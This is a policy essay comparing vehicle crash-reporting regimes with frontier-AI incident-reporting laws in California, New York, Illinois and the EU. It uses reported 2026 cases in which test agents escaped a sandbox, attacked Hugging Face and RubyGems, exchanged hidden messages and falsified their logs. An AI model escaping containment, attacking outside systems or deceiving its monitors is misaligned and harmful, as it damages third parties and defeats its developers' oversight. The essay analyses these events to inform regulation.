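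The five days begin when the company receives "notice", which can be a news story, a lawsuit or a customer's complaint. The company must report even unverified allegations. NHTSA can seek up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or untruthful answers, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### What NHTSA publishes

The monthly spreadsheets on NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page list the company, vehicle model, month and a description for each crash. NHTSA removes personal information, the exact date and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number. Companies may also ask the agency to withhold three items as business secrets: the software version, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative.

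The narrative is often the most useful part of a crash report. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* page reproduces a report from June 2026 in which an Avride robotaxi had stopped at a flashing red light in Dallas when a pickup truck behind it failed to stop. The public version omits the day and the street names but still shows that the robotaxi was standing still. A bare count would not distinguish this crash from one in which the robotaxi drove into the truck.

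In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained that Tesla was the only company to redact crash details routinely, and asked why the agency allows it (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). NHTSA's stated policy is to keep material that a company claims is confidential from the public until the agency's chief counsel rules on the claim, so even a weak claim keeps crash details hidden until then.

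### The third amendment and the 2026 renewal

The current version of the order, its third amendment, took effect on 16 June 2025 and requires less of companies. Before then, they had to report the most serious crashes within one day and send an update within ten. They also had to report every crash of an automated driving system, however minor, and file a monthly report even if they had nothing to disclose. A Level 2 crash was reportable if a vehicle was towed, even if the crash met no other criterion. Several companies often reported the same crash, whereas now one report is usually enough.

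NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the agency lengthened the deadline because companies had to keep staff on call through weekends and holidays to meet the one-day limit, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. NHTSA adds that most companies contact it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. Such contact can still omit important facts, as when Cruise contacted regulators promptly in 2023 but left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

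The agency expects 9,574 reports and updates a year under the new terms. It estimates that these will take 19,208 hours, down from 31,319, and cost the whole industry about $2.4 million in labour. Even the old requirements were cheap for carmakers. The amendment makes trends harder to interpret, because a fall in reports after June 2025 may reflect the narrower rules rather than safer vehicles.

The order needs periodic renewal. Its reporting duty lasts three years from April 2025. Separately, federal paperwork law excuses people from answering an agency's standing questions unless the White House's Office of Management and Budget has a current approval for them. The office last approved the order's questions in March 2023, for three years. In May 2026, NHTSA asked for three more years of approval on the 2025 terms. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a regulation.

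NHTSA had received fourteen comments by then, most of them supportive. Consumer Reports backed the renewal in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* but objected to keeping the crash narratives secret, arguing that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. NHTSA replied that federal law requires it to protect business secrets and that it would keep reviewing what companies withhold.

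Consumer Reports also objected to the definition of notice, because a company that does not collect crash data may never receive notice of a crash. It cited the NTSB's investigation of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not set up the data-collection programme to transmit crash data. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, when NTSB investigators called. Consumer Reports wants companies that have the technical ability to monitor their vehicles to be required to find and report crashes.

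NHTSA kept the definition and pointed out that notice can come from any source and in any form. This doesn't answer the objection, because a company that receives no notice still doesn't have to report. The gap matters most for driver assistance in privately owned cars, since a robotaxi operator watches its fleet closely and will usually know about a crash within minutes.

### From Avride's crash reports to a recall

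Avride has offered rides to the public in Dallas through Uber's app since December 2025. Over the next few months it reported a series of crashes there and in Austin. NHTSA's investigators watched video of each crash and saw Avride's cars change lanes into vehicles beside them, fail to slow for traffic ahead, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. An Avride employee was in the driver's seat during each crash. The crashes damaged property and allegedly caused one minor injury.

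On 6 May 2026 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE26003), the first stage of a defect investigation. The opening document, NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), lists 16 crashes, all known from reports under the order, and no complaints from the public. Sixteen mostly minor collisions in two cities would have been easy to miss if the order had not brought the reports to one office that could see the pattern.

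NHTSA sent Avride detailed questions on 26 June. The company answered on 7 August, after reviewing the crashes and its records of near misses and of times the automated system had disengaged. On 13 August its safety board decided there was a defect to report, and six days later Avride filed a recall covering all 223 vehicles that had run the software. The system could veer or merge into the next lane without enough room and with too little warning for the person at the wheel to prevent a collision.

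Avride's chronology, filed as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), makes the order's contribution look smaller. Avride had released three software updates to fix the fault between 5 January and 26 March, and finished installing them on 27 April, nine days before NHTSA opened its evaluation. The only repair still under way was an added warning that alerts the operator to an imminent collision. It had reached 60% of the fleet by 8 August, and Avride aimed to finish by the end of the month. Avride also writes that NHTSA cited 21 incidents, but the agency's opening document cites 16.

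The crash reports therefore did not cause the main repair, but they did make Avride examine the crashes together, acknowledge a safety defect and describe it publicly. Otherwise, Avride could have changed its software without telling anyone what had been wrong. *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026), NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, also sets out a follow-up schedule of eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones. The recall covers only the sideways movements, although NHTSA opened the evaluation to examine the failures to slow down and the collisions with stationary objects as well.

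### The penalty for Cruise's incomplete reports

All of this depends on reports that describe what happened. According to the Products Liability Law Reporter, NHTSA alleged that Cruise's reports on the San Francisco crash omitted material information about what the car did after the impact, when it dragged the pedestrian. Cruise settled in September 2024 through a consent order, an agreement the agency can enforce. The company paid $1.5 million and, according to the order, amended four reports to describe more fully what its driving system had done.

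Cruise's $1.5 million fine was about 1% of today's maximum, but the supervision that came with it was more intrusive. Cruise had to submit a plan for improving its reporting and meet NHTSA every quarter for two years, with an optional third. It also had to report how many miles its vehicles travelled, according to Tesla North's *NHTSA Slaps $1.5 Million Fine on Cruise for Crash Reporting Failure* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business less than three months later, which left NHTSA with little to supervise.

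Federal prosecutors in San Francisco pursued a criminal case over the same reports. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. The possibility of criminal prosecution may deter executives more than the civil penalty does.

### Why crash counts need miles

Cruise's duty to report mileage was unusual. The order itself does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. Miles driven are the usual *exposure measure*, the amount of use against which incidents are counted. If one company reports 20 crashes in 10 million miles and another reports five in 500,000 miles, the first has four times as many crashes, but its rate is two per million miles, compared with ten for the second.

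The miles needed to say anything about deaths are very large. The formula applied earlier to California's 50,000 test miles works for deaths too. Setting e^(−rn) at 5% and solving for n gives the miles a company must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate per mile is below r:

n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to automated vehicles in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American traffic then killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles, which makes r 1.09 × 10^−8 and n about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during those miles would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

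Even 275 million miles would show only that the cars were probably no worse than human drivers. Estimating their death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the count (1.96/√96 ≈ 0.2). At the human death rate, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that count.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the first calculation gives about 3.9 million miles for injuries, which a working robotaxi fleet can cover quickly. This makes reports of less serious crashes useful, though a car that avoids minor collisions may still have a rare and deadly fault. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful for software. For example, Avride changed the relevant part of its system three times in under three months, and miles driven on the old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

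In 2026, NHTSA refused requests to require mileage reporting under the order. It said the order was an early-warning mechanism for finding defects, not a means of "apples-to-apples" comparison, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. This is a fair defence as far as finding defects is concerned. Investigators could see from the videos that Avride's cars were merging into other vehicles, and did not need a crash rate to recognise the problem.

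But companies also advertise their safety, and the federal data is not enough to check their claims. According to The Machine Record, an online incident register, Avride responded to the investigation by saying that its incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage. The order requires companies to report incidents but not mileage. Companies that operate their own fleets already know their mileage, and adding a monthly total to a form would cost them very little.

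Mileage data alone would not make every comparison fair. The senators' letter, which draws on a Reuters investigation, lists several problems with Tesla's claims for Full Self-Driving, its Level 2 driver assistance, including three choices that make Tesla look safer. Tesla attributed a crash to the system only if it was on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. It compared its own air-bag crashes with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader category that includes many milder collisions. It also compared its relatively new cars with the whole American fleet, which is older and has fewer modern safety features.

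Differences in data collection can distort the order's own counts too. A company whose cars transmit detailed crash data will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, so better monitoring may make it look worse. Miles also differ in difficulty. A robotaxi in a city centre meets more pedestrians than a car on a motorway but travels more slowly, so a national average is a poor benchmark for either. The senators asked NHTSA to collect data on road types and operating conditions along with mileage, and to require reports of incidents without a collision, such as a car blocking an ambulance.

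### California's disengagement counts

California did collect mileage, but paired it with a poor measure of safety. For years the DMV required companies testing automated vehicles to report every *disengagement*, which is when the technology fails or safety requires the test driver to take over. Every year, newspapers published a simple ranking of the companies by miles per disengagement.

In the 2019 reports, the Chinese company Baidu ranked first, with one disengagement every 18,050 miles, compared with one about every 206 miles a year earlier. Baidu drove only 108,300 miles in California in 2019, with six disengagements, while Waymo drove about 1.45 million miles. Few people in the industry believed that Baidu had become nearly 90 times safer in a year or had overtaken Waymo.

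A company could improve its disengagement figures by testing on easy roads, or by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous. Companies also had some discretion over which takeovers to count as necessary for safety. Cruise's figures were among the best, but Kyle Vogt, then its president, wrote in January 2020 that it was a myth that disengagements showed whether a vehicle was ready for commercial use. The DMV's rules of April 2026 replaced the disengagement report with reports on more specific problems, such as system failures and vehicles that get stuck in the road.

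Crashes are better to count than disengagements because they are harder to redefine and a company gains nothing by letting one happen. Disengagements are still useful inside a company, where engineers know the circumstances. Avride used its own disengagements in the review that led to its recall.

### The NTSB's investigation in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by an automated vehicle. The NTSB spent 20 months establishing why neither the software nor the test driver behind the wheel had stopped the car.

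Uber took part in the investigation and supplied data, as companies usually do, but the board reached its own conclusions. Federal law bars the use of the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to withhold information.

The investigators found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, then classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving into the car's path. Uber had not designed it to allow for pedestrians outside a crossing. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to prevent needless hard braking. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking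 while the automated system was driving.

The driver had been watching a television programme on her phone. The board named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber had removed the second employee from each car and seldom checked whether the remaining one was watching the road. The board also faulted Arizona for insufficient oversight of testing.

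Crash reports alone would probably not have exposed these faults. In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber. If NHTSA's order had existed then, the agency would have received mostly reports of other drivers' mistakes. The one-second delay was visible in Uber's design documents and software, which no regulator had asked to see.

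In its 2019 report the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require every company testing on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, and that the agency evaluate each one. NHTSA has kept the assessments voluntary.

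## Reporting duties for frontier AI, tested on OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California already had a law requiring frontier developers to report their worst failures, but state officials said this breach fell below the reporting threshold. A robotaxi company, by contrast, has to tell NHTSA when one of its cars scrapes a parked van. In Europe, OpenAI did notify the regulator, although it is unclear whether the law required it to.

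### The duty in California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report any *critical safety incident* involving their frontier models. The text of the act in AGORA lists four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
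- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report need only include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend its report. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page describes a secure portal where both developers and the public can submit reports.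 The office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public.

Only the attorney general can sue over a missing report, and only if the company is a large frontier developer. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the act sets no penalty for them if they ignore it.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The public will get only the anonymised annual report. That report may have to be vague, because there are so few frontier developers that a detailed account of any notable incident would probably identify the company.

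Large developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, which could reveal a danger before it causes an incident. But the summaries cover only the assessments a developer chooses to carry out. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out, in its recommendations for amending SB 53, that a company can therefore limit what the state learns by assessing its risks less thoroughly. SB 53 also doesn't authorise the office to share these summaries.

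New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). New York amended its law in March 2026 to match California's but kept a shorter reporting deadline, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. New York gives developers 72 hours to report. Illinois's emergency management agency administers that state's law, according to KPMG. An event outside California's definition is therefore outside all three laws.

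### The duty in the European Union

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The Act calls an incident serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

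The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI replaces "undue delay" with fixed deadlines. Companies sign the code voluntarily and follow it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI is a signatory. The deadlines are in the code's Commitment 9, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises:

| What happened | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
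| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting deadline is shorter for a cybersecurity breach than for a death, presumably because an attack may still be spreading and other companies can protect themselves if warned in time.

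The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence, the company's response and any recommendations for the authorities. If the company doesn't yet know something, it notes the gap and files anyway. It then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must include an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns the company has noticed, such as near misses. Companies keep the records for at least five years.

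The European Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. The template has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which act legal finds surprising in a system built on successive reports.

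### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had reduced the safeguards that normally stop the models from carrying out attacks so that it could see their full ability, and it ran the agents in an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents escaped, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

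Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI identified them as its own five days later.

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research then examined the incident with OpenAI's permission and published a report in late August. The agents had been leaving secret messages for one another inside OpenAI's systems. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 of them found the message board and 700 joined the attack. The agents had also falsified parts of their own activity logs. There were no known injuries, and the financial damage appears to have been small.

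### California's four categories

In July, Arnold and Llerena compared the breach with SB 53's definition. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control do not apply because the agents caused no injury. Loss of control describes the event well, but the act counts it only when someone is hurt or dies. The breach also fell far short of the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage that define a catastrophe.

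That left deception, which has three conditions. One is that the agents must have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. In July, it was unclear from public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and Arnold and Llerena noted that the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task. The findings about secret messages and false logs have since made the case for deception much stronger.

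The behaviour must also have occurred outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this condition too, because OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking inside a closed environment. As far as anyone has disclosed, OpenAI was not testing whether its agents would deceive it or attack a real company. KQED, however, takes the condition to exclude the tests OpenAI was running.

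The hardest condition to meet is a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena argue that an incident with little financial harm and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties, and that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential damage somewhat. A reasonable counterargument is that OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are both kinds of conduct listed in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. It remains unclear whether this made harm on the scale of $1 billion materially more likely. The developer makes the first judgment, and it has an obvious interest in concluding that the risk did not materially increase.

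On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings, but the office was still defending the threshold in September. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

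It is also uncertain whether the unreleased model was a "frontier model". LawAI notes that public information does not establish whether OpenAI trained it with more than 10^26 operations. As training becomes more efficient, models below that threshold will match today's frontier models, and the reporting duty will not apply to incidents involving them, even at companies the act otherwise covers.

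Arnold and Llerena's broader objection is that a developer does not have to report an incident until it knows that the incident was deceptive and raised the risk of catastrophe, but officials need the report to find out whether either is true. NHTSA avoided this problem by requiring companies to report unverified allegations.

### The European rules on the same facts

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also fits the breach poorly. LawAI finds only one part that might apply, serious harm to property, and "property" there appears to mean physical objects. The drafters wrote the definition for AI systems, meaning products with a particular use, and left it unchanged when they added rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT.

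The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that extend "serious incident" to serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, and the Code of Practice does the same. The guidelines' examples include a model that copies its own weights out of a secure environment, which suggests that a breach can count when the model is the attacker. On this reading, OpenAI had five days to report. The guidelines and the code don't bind the courts, but the Commission has said it will follow its guidelines when it enforces the rules.

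It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that is still being tested. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exempts OpenAI's tests, The Next Web reported in October 2026 in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but no court has decided whether an isolated test becomes a real-world one when it reaches another company's servers.

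LawAI's argument for avoiding the exemption depends on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents compromised Hugging Face. The Act covers incidents to which a model contributes indirectly, so Sol's part in the attack could make the whole incident reportable, including the unreleased model's role. Some legal scholars go further and hold that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, but OpenAI has said it never intended to release the other model. If that model had acted alone, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker, even though the danger would have been about the same.

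OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. It did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials, and it has not disclosed whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may partly explain this record.

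The duty to report had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking it until 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Reuters (December 2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. A formal case would probably require the Commission to take a position on the research exemption, which would matter to every developer that tests unreleased models.

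### How much harm triggers a report

| | NHTSA's crash order | SB 53 | EU AI Act with the Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least that triggers a report | Any property damage, if the automated car hit something | An injury from stolen weights or loss of control, or deception that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | A serious cybersecurity breach, or serious harm to one person's health or to property |
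| What the company must judge | Whether the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash | Whether the risk of a catastrophe has materially risen | Whether the harm or breach is serious, and whether the Act covers the model |
| Deadline | Five days, or the 15th of the next month for minor crashes | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Two to 15 days |
| What the public sees | An entry for each crash, with redactions | An anonymised annual report | Nothing as a matter of routine |

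NHTSA's reporting trigger works because a company only has to establish whether the car hit something, without deciding what the crash means. A comparable trigger for AI would be a model entering a computer system without the owner's permission. OpenAI could have recognised the Hugging Face breach as such an event as soon as it traced the agents, without assessing the probability of a catastrophe.

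Reports of minor incidents can also reveal a problem when taken together. NHTSA's investigators identified Avride's fault from a series of mostly minor crashes. OpenAI's agents were involved in incidents in May, June and July. An official who knew of the first two might have questioned OpenAI about how it was containing its agents before they reached Hugging Face. None of the three state laws clearly required OpenAI to report any of these incidents.

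Even with a lower threshold, a company could only report events it noticed. Noticing them may be harder with AI than with cars, because an agent can hide an intrusion from its developer by falsifying its logs. LawAI would therefore pair a wider definition with a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company couldn't avoid reporting by not looking.

### What could stand in for miles

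Better reporting would give regulators a count of incidents, but they would still lack a rate. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from November, refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Nobody outside the companies knows how much work the models did in the same period, so nobody can tell whether the models are getting safer or which developer has the best record. Automated driving has the same problem when companies withhold their mileage, but everyone agrees that miles are the right measure there, while frontier AI has no agreed equivalent.

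Tasks, agent-hours or tokens could serve as the exposure measure for AI agents. Tasks are the easiest to understand, but one task might be answering an email and another several days of programming. Agent-hours account for length, but an agent on faster chips does more in an hour, and one waiting for a program to finish does nothing. Developers already count tokens to bill customers, but companies divide text into tokens differently, and the same number of tokens that is harmless in a poem might be dangerous in commands to a live server.

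The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. Suppose one company's agents complete 2 million tasks of six minutes each, another's complete 200,000 tasks of five hours each, and each company has four incidents. Per million tasks, the first has two incidents and the second has 20. But the first company's agents worked for 200,000 hours and the second's for a million, so per million agent-hours the first has 20 incidents and the second has four. The first company could truthfully claim to be ten times safer per task, and the second could claim to be five times safer per hour.

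The closest equivalent to a mile driven on a public road may be an action that an agent takes on a system outside its developer's control, such as sending a request to a website. Counting these actions would measure activity only where outsiders are at risk. The count can grow quickly, as Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions in the attack. But a developer may not know that its agent has escaped, and would then leave out the actions that matter most.

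Counting incidents is just as hard. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website because the practice form it was meant to use had failed to load. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the applications came in May and August. They could count as one incident, two or 20, whereas everyone counts the attack on Hugging Face, which involved 700 agents, as one.

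The mileage calculation for driving treats each mile as roughly independent, but copies of a model share the same weights and therefore the same faults, and OpenAI's agents were also exchanging messages. A million hours of work by such agents is weaker evidence than the formula would suggest. Developers also replace their models every few months, and a test with the safeguards turned down is a poor guide to ordinary use. A fair measure would need separate rates for tests, internal use and customer use.

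None of these units has become standard, in part because no regulator has required one. SB 53's four-item report and the EU's longer one both omit the amount of use. Companies also regard their usage figures as commercially sensitive. Even an agreed unit would have no benchmark, because nobody has measured how often human contractors break into another company's servers per thousand hours of work.

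### The METR and Redwood inquiry

Much of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from METR and Redwood, to which OpenAI voluntarily gave access. OpenAI let them examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode AI, praised their report but said it left open what OpenAI knew and when.

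Under OpenAI's terms, METR and Redwood could examine what the agents had done, much as the NTSB, investigating the death in Tempe, examined what Uber's software had done. But the board's most useful findings concerned how Uber had set up its tests and supervised its drivers, and an inquiry on those terms would have had to leave most of that out.

The NTSB has a legal right to evidence, and the company under investigation does not choose the investigator. A frontier developer that disliked a report could invite a more agreeable investigator next time. METR and Redwood published about five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, while the NTSB took 20 months to produce its final report on Tempe. Fast reporting is valuable when developers replace models so often, but it doesn't require giving up independence. The NTSB also publishes preliminary findings, which took about two months in the Tempe case.

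OpenAI may have had legal reasons for its limits. Federal law keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages, but no similar rule protects a company that opens its records to METR. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also announced his own investigation of the breach. A public investigator covered by a rule like the NTSB's could ask about management failures without producing a report that plaintiffs could use in their lawsuits.

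GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU's rules don't require an independent outside investigation either. For California, LawAI recommends giving the Office of Emergency Services the power to compel records and testimony, examine the systems with help from outside experts, and publish its findings. Developers would have to preserve evidence for five years. This would go beyond the NTSB model in one respect, because the same office would receive incident reports and investigate the incidents.

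### The case for a high threshold

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Large technology companies deal with attempted intrusions all the time, and agents make many small mistakes. An office that received reports of all of them might overlook a serious one. The California Report gave a similar warning. Reporting during an incident also takes engineers away from responding to it.

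In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Satya Thallam (2026) gives a different reason for restraint. Thallam argues that the recent escapes resulted from badly built test environments, which long-standing cybersecurity standards would have prevented, rather than from models outsmarting the people overseeing them. If so, the breach is weaker evidence of rising catastrophic risk, and the state's reading of SB 53 becomes more plausible. Thallam still thinks Congress could set up incident reporting. A poorly built test environment at a company whose models can hack is worth knowing about, just as the one-second delay in Uber's software was.

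The worry about too many reports is reasonable, but it applies to a threshold far lower than the one most critics want. NHTSA handles thousands of crash reports a year with little burden on carmakers, and there are far fewer frontier developers than companies subject to its reporting order. Arnold and Llerena argue that a duty to supply a date and a short description can safely cover many events, and that lawmakers should save narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures. They suggest that companies send a brief notice while an incident is in progress and provide the details once they have dealt with it.

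### Proposals to change the duty

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for mandatory disclosure of hacks by AI agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had supported only after Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants the act to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

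That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It probably would not cover Anthropic's visa applications, since the model used a public form and the State Department said its systems were never compromised. It would also exclude agents that falsify their logs but stay inside the developer's network, though such behavior may be the clearest early warning.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, objected that monitoring during development would burden smaller companies and protect OpenAI's lead, though he conceded that the protections might be necessary. His objection has some force against compulsory monitoring, which needs staff and computing power. It has much less against a wider duty to report, because writing a paragraph about what went wrong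 would add little to the expenses of a company that can pay to train a model with 10^26 operations.

LawAI's proposed definition is wider than OpenAI's and easier to apply. A developer would have to report unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model circumventing its controls, an autonomous cyberattack, or damage to critical infrastructure, whether or not anyone came to harm. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Developers would also have to report near misses, and the Office of Emergency Services could add categories by regulation. That power would fix an omission in SB 53, which requires the state to reconsider its definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, but not its definition of a critical safety incident.

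California's legislature ended its session without changing the definition. In September Newsom signed two related laws, one on organisations that verify the safety of AI models and one on AI auditors. Then, on 18 September, he signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which directed officials to recommend amendments by 16 November, including a definition that covers "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like the recent ones. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), published while officials were preparing those recommendations, likewise concluded that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

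The recommendations, released on 18 November, would expand incident reporting and let the state order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency, but they have no legal force until the legislature acts. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any amendment. At the end of November, companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

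The White House has begun work on a federal reporting channel. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the administration's new AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the process, according to Hoefer. Congress has passed no law requiring such reports. If the process becomes written federal guidance at least as strict as SB 53, the California act lets the state accept compliance with that guidance in place of its own reporting duty.

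## Approval before sale, self-certification and recall

European regulators check a vehicle's design before it can be sold, a process called *type approval*. American makers certify their own vehicles, called *self-certification*, and must recall them if they prove defective. The EU AI Act has elements of both systems, but its rules for the most capable general-purpose models are much closer to the American system for cars.

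### How the EU approves a driverless vehicle

The main rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers vehicles that drive themselves within a predefined area, along a fixed route or in a car park. A maker applies to the approval authority of one member state. The maker must describe the system's sensors, software and functions, and the conditions in which it can operate, such as road type, weather and top speed. It must also declare that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. The regulation defines this as a higher risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable service, whereas California's new rules leave the phrase undefined.

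The authority keeps the formal documents for at least ten years after production ends. The maker may keep its most sensitive hazard analyses on its own premises, where inspectors can read them. The same arrangement might suit a frontier developer that is reluctant to hand over details of its models.

The authority also audits the company's *safety management system*, meaning the processes, training and tools it uses to find hazards, test vehicles and handle incidents. A company that passes gets a certificate valid for up to three years. The authority can check on the company at any time, and must withdraw the certificate if it finds major failings that the company does not fix immediately. The company could then lose its approval for every vehicle type that relied on the certificate.

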